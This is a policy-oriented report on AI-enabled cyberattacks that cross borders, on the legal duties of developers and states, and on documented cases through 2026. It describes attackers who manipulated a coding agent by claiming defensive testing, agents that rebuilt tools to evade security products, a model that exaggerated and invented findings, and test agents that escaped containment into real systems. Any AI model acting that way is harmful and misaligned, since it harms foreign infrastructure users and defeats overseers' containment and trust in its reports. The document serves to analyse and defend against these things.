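# AI-enabled cyberattacks that cross borders: harm to foreign critical infrastructure and what AI developers owe other states

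## What is a cross-border spillover, and who could owe a duty to whom?

A cross-border spillover is harm in one country caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a company developed, hosted or tested in another. The gravest spillovers are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and payments, whose failure would endanger life or basic services. A criminal may use the model to attack such a system, or the model may break in by itself, perhaps without anyone intending it. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which closed four years of talks on the security of computer networks, member states noted that AI models had made malicious activity easier to take up.

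Many of the people at risk live outside the countries that supervise the companies building these models. They cannot vote in those countries and usually have no contract with the companies. Whether anyone owes them protection depends on which two parties are involved and what kind of rule applies between them.

### The terms

The company that trains a model and decides how to test and release it is the developer. Its home state is the country in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, it works. The affected state is the country whose infrastructure suffers the harm or faces the risk of it. ("State" means a country here, except where the name of an American state makes the other sense plain.)

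Both terms adapt an older pair from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, called the country where a risky activity takes place the "State of origin" and a country at risk of harm from it the "State likely to be affected". Harm counts as transboundary when it falls on any other country, even one that is not a neighbour. The second term applies before anything has gone wrong, and the Commission counted both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser but still significant harm as risks.

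The 2001 articles do not fit perfectly. They cover only activities that risk harm "through their physical consequences", and it is debatable whether training or renting out software is such an activity, even when it leads to pumps stopping in another country. The activity is also harder to locate than a chemical works, because a developer may have its offices in one country and its servers in another. Luo (2026), in a conference paper on state duties and computing infrastructure, points out that cloud companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access, so the country where the servers are may have some leverage of its own.

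United Nations members have explicitly said that each state decides for itself which of its systems are critical. Developers therefore have no agreed international list of systems their models must never touch. Some critical systems serve several countries, and the same governments warned that damage to them could spread across a region or further.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing when better ones appear. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. A company can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. An attacker could stop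 a water company's pumps with an older model if that model can find the flaw in the control system. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told a state agency to review the definition every year.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps with little human direction. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, describes agents that connect to external systems through programming interfaces and write and run their own code. Such agents can carry out an attack that a chatbot could only explain to a person, and because they work online, their targets may be in any country.

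A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that help determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls can watch for misuse and close accounts. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run them, and the developer can't monitor those copies or cut off access to them.

### An invented case

Suppose a company in state A trains a frontier model and rents it out over the internet. A criminal group in state B opens accounts under false names, connects the model to hacking tools and sets it to work as an agent. No official in A or B takes part. The agent breaks into the control system of a water utility in state C, and the group shuts down the pumps and demands a ransom. A town goes without clean water for four days, some residents fall ill, and the local hospital has to send patients elsewhere.

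A is the home state and C the affected state. B is neither of these. It is the country from which the criminals worked.

Small changes to the facts would change who was involved and what they could have done. If the model's weights had been open, the group would not have needed an account, and the developer would have had nothing to monitor. If the developer's own agent had strayed from a test into the utility's network, neither a criminal group nor state B would have been involved.

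### What kinds of rule there are

A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds those that have joined it. Customary law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and with narrow exceptions it binds all states, whether or not they have signed anything. National law consists of the rules made by a country's legislature, regulators and courts, and it binds people and companies within its jurisdiction. Soft law consists of norms and pledges that states or companies accept without becoming legally bound by them.

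Diplomats who deal with cyberattacks distinguish binding rules from voluntary norms. In *International law*, a study of the United Nations talks, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) trace how governments came to negotiate the two under separate headings. A group of government experts first explicitly recognised in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of computer networks. Member states agree that the 11 voluntary norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations. Governments remain split over whether existing law is enough. Russia, China, Iran and others argued for new binding rules, while the European Union, Japan, Australia and others wanted to concentrate on applying existing ones. Brazil and the Philippines were among those that saw no contradiction between the two approaches.

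Wording is a poor guide to a text's legal status. In its 2001 articles on prevention, the International Law Commission wrote that the state of origin "shall take all appropriate measures" against significant harm. The articles are not a treaty, although this wording sounds like one. The General Assembly merely took note of them, according to a United Nations paper on their history. A rule in such a draft binds a state only if the same rule is also custom or appears in a treaty the state has joined.

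Promises and moral arguments are also distinct from legal duties. If the developer in A had pledged to warn foreign utilities about dangerous abilities in its models, the pledge by itself would be soft law at most. But legislation can turn voluntary practices into legal duties. California found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, then required large developers to write, publish and comply with them. One might also argue that a company which profits from a dangerous product has a moral duty to warn anyone the product endangers, wherever they live. That may well be right, but it would not show that any law requires the warning.

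International law mostly binds states because states make it, largely for one another. The International Law Commission (2006), in its work on claims between states, recalls that individuals at first had no place in international law and no rights under it. Individuals and companies have since gained more rights than duties. People hold rights under human rights treaties, and companies hold property rights under investment treaties. A few rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, bind individuals directly, but the Partnership on AI's staff, writing in Just Security, treat companies as outside the binding rules altogether and subject only to voluntary principles on business and human rights. If A and C had an investment treaty, the treaty could protect the developer's data centre in C, while the developer owed C nothing under it.

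### Four relationships

The invented case involves four separate relationships, which are easy to confuse when asking what "AI companies owe the world".

International law governs what A owes C, because both are states. A did not attack the utility, and the company's conduct does not count as A's merely because the company is based there. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) give two reasons for this rule. It limits a state's responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and it respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state may still be responsible for its own failure to take necessary measures against private conduct. In the standard example, private individuals seize a foreign embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is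 responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building. C would therefore have to complain about something A's government did or failed to do, such as ignoring a warning about the model. A state's duty to take reasonable measures against serious harm from its territory is called due diligence, and how far it extends to AI is unsettled. The Partnership on AI's staff say only that it "arguably" applies to agents.

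B's duty to C belongs to the same body of law, but B had different means at hand. Its police could arrest the group, though B had no say in how the company in A built or released the model. Under two of the voluntary norms that United Nations members reaffirmed in 2025, a state should not knowingly allow its territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts through computer networks, and it should respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure. The word "knowingly" matters because B's officials in the invented case may have known nothing until C called. A and B each answer for their own conduct under their own obligations, so C might have a good claim against one and none against the other.

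The developer's duty to people and bodies in C falls mainly under national law, above all tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. An article in Lawfare sets out the basic principle for AI developers: everyone must take reasonable care to avoid harming other people or their property, and a company owes that care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. On this principle, the utility in C could have a claim even though it has no contract with the developer. The border might still defeat that claim, because it is unclear which country's courts would hear the case and whose law they would apply, and a judgment in C would do little for the utility unless it was enforced in A. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees a general mismatch between global AI supply chains and liability rules that stop at national borders. Tran also argues that research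 on responsible AI has focused far more on preventing harm than on dealing with it afterwards, and looks for models in the schemes that compensate people for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.

A's law or C's law can also place duties on the developer. A can regulate the company because it works there, and C can try to if the company does business in C. The developer generally owes these duties to the government that imposes them. In California, for example, a developer of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. State officials may pass the reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. If A had a law like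 this, the developer could report within 15 days and the water engineers in C might still not be told about the incident.

Luo proposes that states carry out their own duties, where they have them, by regulating private providers of computing power, with heavier obligations where the possible harm is graver or more likely and where the provider knows more and controls more. Luo does not claim that the providers themselves owe a general duty of diligence under international law. The same reasoning can be extended to developers, so A might fulfil its duty to C by regulating the company. If A demands too little, the failure is A's, and if A demands enough but the company disobeys, the company has broken A's law. In neither case has the company broken a duty to C under international law.

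### Owing something to C and owing something to its people

Lawyers long inferred a wrong to the state from a wrong to its citizens, whereas the town's residents might assume the reverse, that if A wronged their country, A must have wronged them. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote that whoever ill-treats a citizen indirectly injures the state. On that basis, a government may take up the claim of one of its people or companies against another state, a procedure known as diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission called the idea behind it a fiction and an exaggeration, since the government is also asserting the injured person's right. The Commission still kept the procedure, because individuals may now have rights under international law but have few ways to enforce them.

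This gives the residents little protection. C has a right to bring their claim but no duty under international law to do so. It could drop the matter to secure a trade deal, and the residents would have no remedy in international law. The Commission recommended only that a government give "due consideration" to acting, especially after a significant injury. C can ordinarily act only for its own nationals, so a foreign student who drank the same water would have to turn to another government. C also cannot use the procedure against the developer, because it exists to hold a state responsible for its own wrongful act.

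Whose losses count also depends on who owes a duty to whom. The International Law Commission's rules on compensation distinguish damage to the state itself, which includes damage to its property and reasonable spending to limit the harm, from damage to its nationals. The water tankers that C's government sent to the town would be C's own loss. The wrecked pumps would be C's loss if the state owned the utility, and a national's loss if private shareholders did. The illnesses would be losses to the people who fell ill. Some international duties are owed directly to individuals, and certain human rights treaties let them petition a court or committee without their government's help, but such a petition would be against a state.

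The residents could sue the developer themselves, whether or not C's government acted. Even if they won and the company paid for their medical bills and lost wages, C would still have paid for the tankers, and A would still be responsible to C for any duty it had broken.

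## How does harm from a model made in one country reach infrastructure in another?

In the invented case, the harm reached the water utility in C through accounts that criminals had opened with the developer. It could also have come from attackers running a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers, from an agent that escaped a test environment, or from knowledge of a flaw in widely used software, which can spread across borders without the model. The developer can see much more of what happens on some of these routes than on others. Nobody can fairly expect it to stop what it has no means of seeing, unless it gave up those means by releasing the weights.

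### A model rented over the internet

The attacker opens an account and connects the model to software that can run programs and reach the internet. That software repeatedly sends a request to the developer's servers, carries out the instructions it gets back and includes the result in the next request. The model stays in the data centre, and the commands that reach the target in C come from the attacker's machines.

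The developer therefore has a record of the requests, the answers and the account details, but it does not see the utility's network. It often can't tell whether the network's owner has given the customer permission to probe it, as owners do when they hire security testers. Attackers have exploited that uncertainty. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount how the people behind a 2025 espionage campaign told a coding agent from the American developer Anthropic that it was doing defensive testing.

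Developers can still do a good deal about such customers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools and outside tips, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, adds that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That wording lets the company decide which governments to tell. The misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Apart from one case that did not concern hacking, none of it involved the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes, so a developer that monitored only its most powerful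 models would have missed nearly all of it.

Banning an attacker cuts off his use of the model, but he keeps any access he has already gained to a network. He can also return under another name or through a middleman. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) listed illegal resellers of model access among the things making attacks cheaper. If a reseller holds the account, the developer's customer records identify the reseller rather than the attacker. The developer's most useful record may then be its log of requests, which can show which organisations abroad the attacker was targeting, possibly before those organisations know.

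### Downloaded weights and attack tools

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, the developer cannot see or stop how it is used. The developer can act only before release, by testing the model, training it to refuse harmful requests, or withholding the weights.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models got to step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards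 to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have had more difficulty using those models for an attack than the results suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the offensive tasks.

The two bodies published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot was due to release the weights in full by 27 July. If the testers had found something far worse, readers of the assessment would have had at most four days to persuade Moonshot not to release them.

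Attack tools spread in the same way as weights. ARTEX is a free program that connects a language model to hacking software and guides it through each stage of an intrusion. A Chinese security engineer put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026. It works with any large language model, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, and the engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, then took it down. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert that described copies, altered versions and a commercial edition still circulating, and more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that researchers had found exposed on the internet by early November. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were distributing it.

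Whether anyone can monitor the use of such a tool depends on which model the attacker connects to it. If a company hosts the model, the requests still go through its servers, and it can look for signs of the tool there. If the weights are open, the company that rents out the computers may be the only outsider able to notice anything. That company could often matter, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and will not run on an ordinary computer. The developer has no leverage left in these cases, so Luo's point about the leverage of cloud companies applies most strongly to them.

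### An agent that gets out of a test

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it an exercise on a closed network, sometimes with the model's safeguards reduced to find out the worst it can do. If the network has an opening that the testers missed, the agent may continue the exercise on other people's computers, which may be in any country. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems in this way. Most of them got in by basic means, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

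The developer has more control over this route than over any other. It chose the exercise, built the network, runs the model and keeps the records, and it does not have to guess a customer's motives. It can cut the connection at any moment if someone is watching or an automatic check works as fast as the agent does.

Woodward and Rogoyski regard such escapes as failures of containment. They think headlines about models "going rogue" draw attention away from the people who disabled the safeguards and did not seal the network. They are surely right about the remedy, at least, since a properly closed network would have protected a foreign hospital whatever one thinks of the model's conduct. They also complain that regulators look mainly at the terms of public release. A rule that applies only from release does not cover tests run months earlier.

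### Knowledge of a shared flaw

The fourth route needs no contact between the model and the victim. A model finds a flaw in a program, perhaps while working for people who want to repair it. Others may then learn of the flaw through a leak, a theft or the announcement of a repair, or their own models may find it independently. Anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to attack unrepaired copies of the program in any country, with or without AI.

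A developer learns of the flaws that its own staff find and those that its partners choose to report. It can decide whom to tell and when, and it can withhold the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Those organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says that restricting a model "only buys time" and notes that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. New Zealand's NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, since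 anyone can read the code, so a developer's silence protects that software even less.

A weakness in cryptography is harder to contain than a flaw in one program. An encryption algorithm is a mathematical method that many manufacturers build into their products, so a weakness in it affects all of them at once, and no single manufacturer can fix it. Both ends of a connection have to use the same algorithm, so a bank in C can't drop a weak one until the banks it deals with abroad can use the replacement. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

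### Shared products and suppliers

All four routes get an attack, or the means for one, as far as C. How many other countries it then reaches depends mostly on what they have in common. The same operating systems, browsers and business programs run nearly everywhere. When Anthropic extended its programme for defenders in June 2026, it estimated that a major attack on the software of most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries, and most provided critical infrastructure to many other countries. Two attacks that predate AI agents and did not need a model show how such connections spread harm.

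On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had not kept track of the codes that would unlock the victims' files. They had planted it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to file taxes. Multinationals with Ukrainian subsidiaries had that software on their networks, and the program spread from there through the companies worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers, and its terminals in the Port of New York and New Jersey switched to paper. The drug maker Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. Hospitals lost a dictation service they rented from the software company Nuance.

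NotPetya spread so easily partly because it used a tool that the American National Security Agency had developed and that hackers had leaked two months before. The tool thus became part of Russia's attack on Ukraine and helped to shut down port terminals in the United States.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya had hit directly. Merck reported costs of about $670 million, FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million, and the eight together lost $1.8 billion. They then studied those companies' customers, most of which had no problems with their own computers. They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had none of the eight as a supplier. For example, they would compare a medical equipment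 maker that shipped with Maersk to one that shipped with a rival.

The customers' yearly operating profits, measured as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what the typical firm in the sample earned. By a conservative estimate, that came to $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Only customers with fewer than five suppliers in the same line of business as the one that was hit had measurable losses. The study found no significant effect on the companies that supplied the eight, or on the customers' own customers.

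These figures come from one attack and from large, mostly listed firms. They exclude hospitals and government agencies, and profits are a poor measure of the harm from a missed vaccine delivery. The result about alternatives is still worrying for infrastructure, because a town can rarely switch water companies the way a manufacturer can sometimes switch shipping lines.

The second attack hit the shared supplier itself. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, and disabled large numbers of home and business modems. The satellite was unharmed. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) counts several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a reference entry from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited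 research centre in Estonia, lists users in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic among those who lost service. Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia that May. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations.

One of the customers was the German wind turbine maker Enercon, which told The Stack that it could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 turbines in central Europe. The turbines' operators had not caused the failure and had no fix to install. Recovery was slow, partly because Viasat sold through distributors and had little direct contact with the people whose modems had failed. It had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March, but thousands of customers were still offline in May.

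Attackers can also use a compromised supplier to reach its customers. According to the FBI's alert, a compromised backup service in one campaign with ARTEX led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 downstream organisations.

Such an attack would have physical effects through industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves, run pumps and switch power lines. Operators buy them to last for decades, the same models are used in plants all over the world, and stopping a plant to update one costs money and sometimes interrupts a public service. Some can be reached from the open internet, often because an engineer needed to look after a remote site. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology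 at scale.

That date may already be too optimistic. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

### How fast each country repairs

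Few organisations install software patches within hours of their release. The usual delay has for years been weeks to months, according to Just Security's article, and poorly funded schools, hospitals and utilities are often the slowest. Some run systems so old that no patch exists. A flaw that is quickly fixed in one country can therefore remain dangerous in another.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If half of the systems still unrepaired get their repair every h days, then after t days the share still open is

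2^(-t/h)

Suppose A and C use the same pump controller, and its manufacturer publishes a repair for a serious flaw on the same day in both countries. h is 30 days in A, where utilities have plenty of engineers, and 120 days in C, where they have few.

| Days since the repair came out | Still open in A (h = 30) | Still open in C (h = 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 14 | 72% | 92% |
| 60 | 25% | 71% |
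| 180 | 2% | 35% |

If attackers need 60 days to turn news of the flaw into a working attack, C has nearly three times as large a share of its pumps open as A, because A repairs its pumps faster. If they need only two days, the two countries are almost equally exposed despite A's better staffing. A would need to halve its backlog every day to have just 25% open after two days. The NCSC assessed in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

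Slow repair still matters when exploitation is fast, because attackers rarely stop after the first week. On these numbers, a controller stays open for an average of 43 days in A and 173 in C (the average is h divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Faster exploitation adds a dangerous opening period in which everyone is exposed and ordinary repair can do little. Keeping a controller off the internet helps, as does getting the repair early. If A's utilities had quietly received the repair 60 days before the public announcement, 24% of their controllers would be open two days after it, compared with 99% in C.

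The formula is a rough guide, and it makes C in particular look safer than it is, because it assumes that every system is eventually repaired. If a fifth of C's controllers are too old to repair, 77% are open after 60 days instead of 71%, and the share never falls below 20%. The formula also covers only the period after a repair is released. Before that, while the manufacturer does not know about the flaw (a zero-day), every system in both countries is open. The formula does not apply to weaknesses that no software update would fix, such as a reused password or the misconfigured equipment through which the attacker got into Viasat's network.

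It also treats each system as separate, but NotPetya could spread from unpatched computers to patched ones on the same network. Microsoft had already released a patch for the Windows flaw that the leaked tool exploited, yet at a company like Maersk, one office that had not installed it could infect many that had. A vulnerable system will not necessarily be attacked, however. According to Just Security's article, attackers have historically used only 5 or 6% of discovered flaws, though models able to exploit flaws unaided could change that.

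### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models to find flaws, so more capable models do not by themselves favour either side. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Mythos moment?* that the two sides face uneven costs, which may favour attackers. The paper is a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but its views are not necessarily the bank's.

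They reason that an attack goes through stages, and at each one the computer returns a clear result that a model can read and learn from. Defenders can use the same feedback to find and fix weaknesses. But a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one open system, so if AI makes weaknesses equally easy for both sides to find, the attacker gains more.

The authors estimate that running a complete attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. These figures are per attempt, and some attempts fail. At $100 per attempt, a model that succeeds one time in ten costs $1,000 per successful attack, excluding what the attacker spends on choosing targets and hiding. A small criminal group could still afford that, and it is far less than a utility spends on security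 in a year.

There is evidence that defenders are gaining too. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Newly published critical-severity flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the fixes may fall off once the backlog is gone, and that the count of flaws also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking.

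For some months the expected attacks did not come. Martin reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that at the start of November experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, though the Linux kernel project, whose code runs a large part of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

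The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it had seen was new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. Woodward and Rogoyski had drawn the same conclusion from earlier campaigns. So far, AI has helped attackers exploit old weaknesses faster and in greater volume, and they have hardly needed new ones. The agency also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, but this helps an organisation only if it has someone monitoring its systems. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on defensive systems to act by themselves.

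The extra repairs help defenders only once they install them. If C's utilities can test and install only so many a month, doubling the number that arrive lengthens the wait for each one and raises h. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that a firm that finds and discloses a flaw in shared code bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit, so firms tend to look for too few flaws. Much of the remaining benefit would go to organisations like the water utility in C, which has no say in how hard the firm looks.

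The same flaw can therefore give attackers the advantage in one country while defenders have it in another. A bank in country A with its own security staff and a capable model may well be safer than it was in 2025. The utility in country C faces more frequent attacks, which cost less to launch, and has a longer list of repairs for the same two engineers.

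## Which AI-enabled attacks and test accidents bear on other countries so far?

By early December 2026, attackers using AI had stolen personal records from institutions in several countries and probed the controllers that run American waterworks and factories. None of the cases below is known to have cut off power, water or medical care. AI agents being tested by American developers had also broken into outside companies, but the best-known victim, Hugging Face, is American too. The thefts are direct evidence of harm across borders, while the case for worse harm rests more on inference from what attackers appear to be preparing and what models have done in tests.

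### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims or their countries.

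The company estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take, so they kept most of the important decisions even though the model did most of the labour. Labour limits how many countries one group can reach, and if people supply only a tenth to a fifth of it, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

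In practice they would manage fewer, because the model was unreliable. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It reported the theft of passwords, system settings and operational data, but no disruption. It also found signs that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams.

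### Thefts from governments, an airline and an energy company

Ten months later, Anthropic described a wider range of users in its September 2026 threat report. One was a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers tied to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

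The model wrote the group's tools, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. When a security product detected one of the tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it. When a defender in one country identifies an attacker's tool, defenders elsewhere usually benefit, but the benefit doesn't last as long if the attacker can rebuild the tool quickly.

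Criminals also used the model to in attacks on several companies. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They broke into one software supplier and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a separate attack on another supplier exposed thousands of customers. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

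The same criminals claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If the claim is true, no other case in Anthropic's cyber reporting comes closer to a physical effect on energy supply. But extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic did not report that anyone changed a current. It did not name the company or the country.

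A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations in energy, healthcare, finance and other sectors. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month.

Anthropic wrote that this group's hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China, but also that the group had retrieved names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both statements can be true only if an automated workflow fetched those records without an operator directing each step. Any count of foreign intrusions therefore depends on whether it includes automated ones.

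Some attackers used other people's accounts. A single French-speaking activist used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic's records would at first have pointed to the keys' owners, who had only failed to protect them.

### Industrial controllers in the United States

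The clearest warning about infrastructure is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), which the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August 2026. PLCs, or programmable logic controllers, are a common kind of industrial controller. The agencies wrote that attackers were using AI to produce attack programs for Siemens controllers in the United States and disguising the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers most often targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

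The agencies judged that the attackers were probably scouting and practising so that they could disrupt plants later. They listed reading from and writing to the controllers' memory among the attackers' techniques, so the activity went beyond looking for exposed machines. They described stopped processes, damaged equipment and safety accidents only as possible consequences. Brian Proctor, who heads a company that tests industrial security, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half would take little effort.

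The advisory identifies neither the attackers nor the model, so it does not establish whether a developer in one country contributed to a threat in another. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states had reported intrusions two weeks earlier, allegedly by Iranian actors targeting the same kind of equipment. According to Greig, the advisory appears to show that this campaign extends beyond water utilities. The agencies did not link the water intrusions to the attacks in the advisory, and nothing in it shows that the water intrusions involved AI.

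The targets were American, but other countries are also at risk. Siemens, a German company, sells its controllers around the world, and a program that works against a controller in Ohio will generally work against the same model with the same settings in Kenya. The agencies also warned that AI sharply reduces the time and expertise needed to write such programs. An attacker without years of experience with industrial equipment may now be able to succeed against a badly protected target.

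### ARTEX in South Korea, Japan and elsewhere

The FBI has issued two warnings about ARTEX, the free program that connects a language model to hacking software. Its alert of 13 November 2026 covered only ARTEX, while its notice of 5 December described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

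The December notice is broader but gives less detail about any one case. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI said that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI named no victims or attackers, but it published 102 internet addresses tied to the activity, which defenders in any country can compare with their own records. That same week, the American cyber defence agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, some on critical infrastructure.

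The November alert, which the local news site Hays Post reproduced, is more useful on actual harm. It says that ARTEX users stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. Greig reported that attackers also used the tool against financial institutions in Japan, and that the attacks became a national scandal in both countries. The FBI said that some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed actors used ARTEX against ConnectWise, the American software company whose backup service gave attackers a route to thousands of other organisations.

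The South Korean thefts resemble the invented case in that an engineer in China published the tool, criminals picked it up, and the victims were in another country. The FBI also reported that the models it found most often on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations were Chinese, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. But the FBI did not specify in its alert which model the thieves in South Korea used, so the alert does not establish which country would be the home state.

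### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents combined previously unknown software flaws with credentials that others had left exposed. Agents running an internal research model that the company had never planned to release caused most of the trouble.

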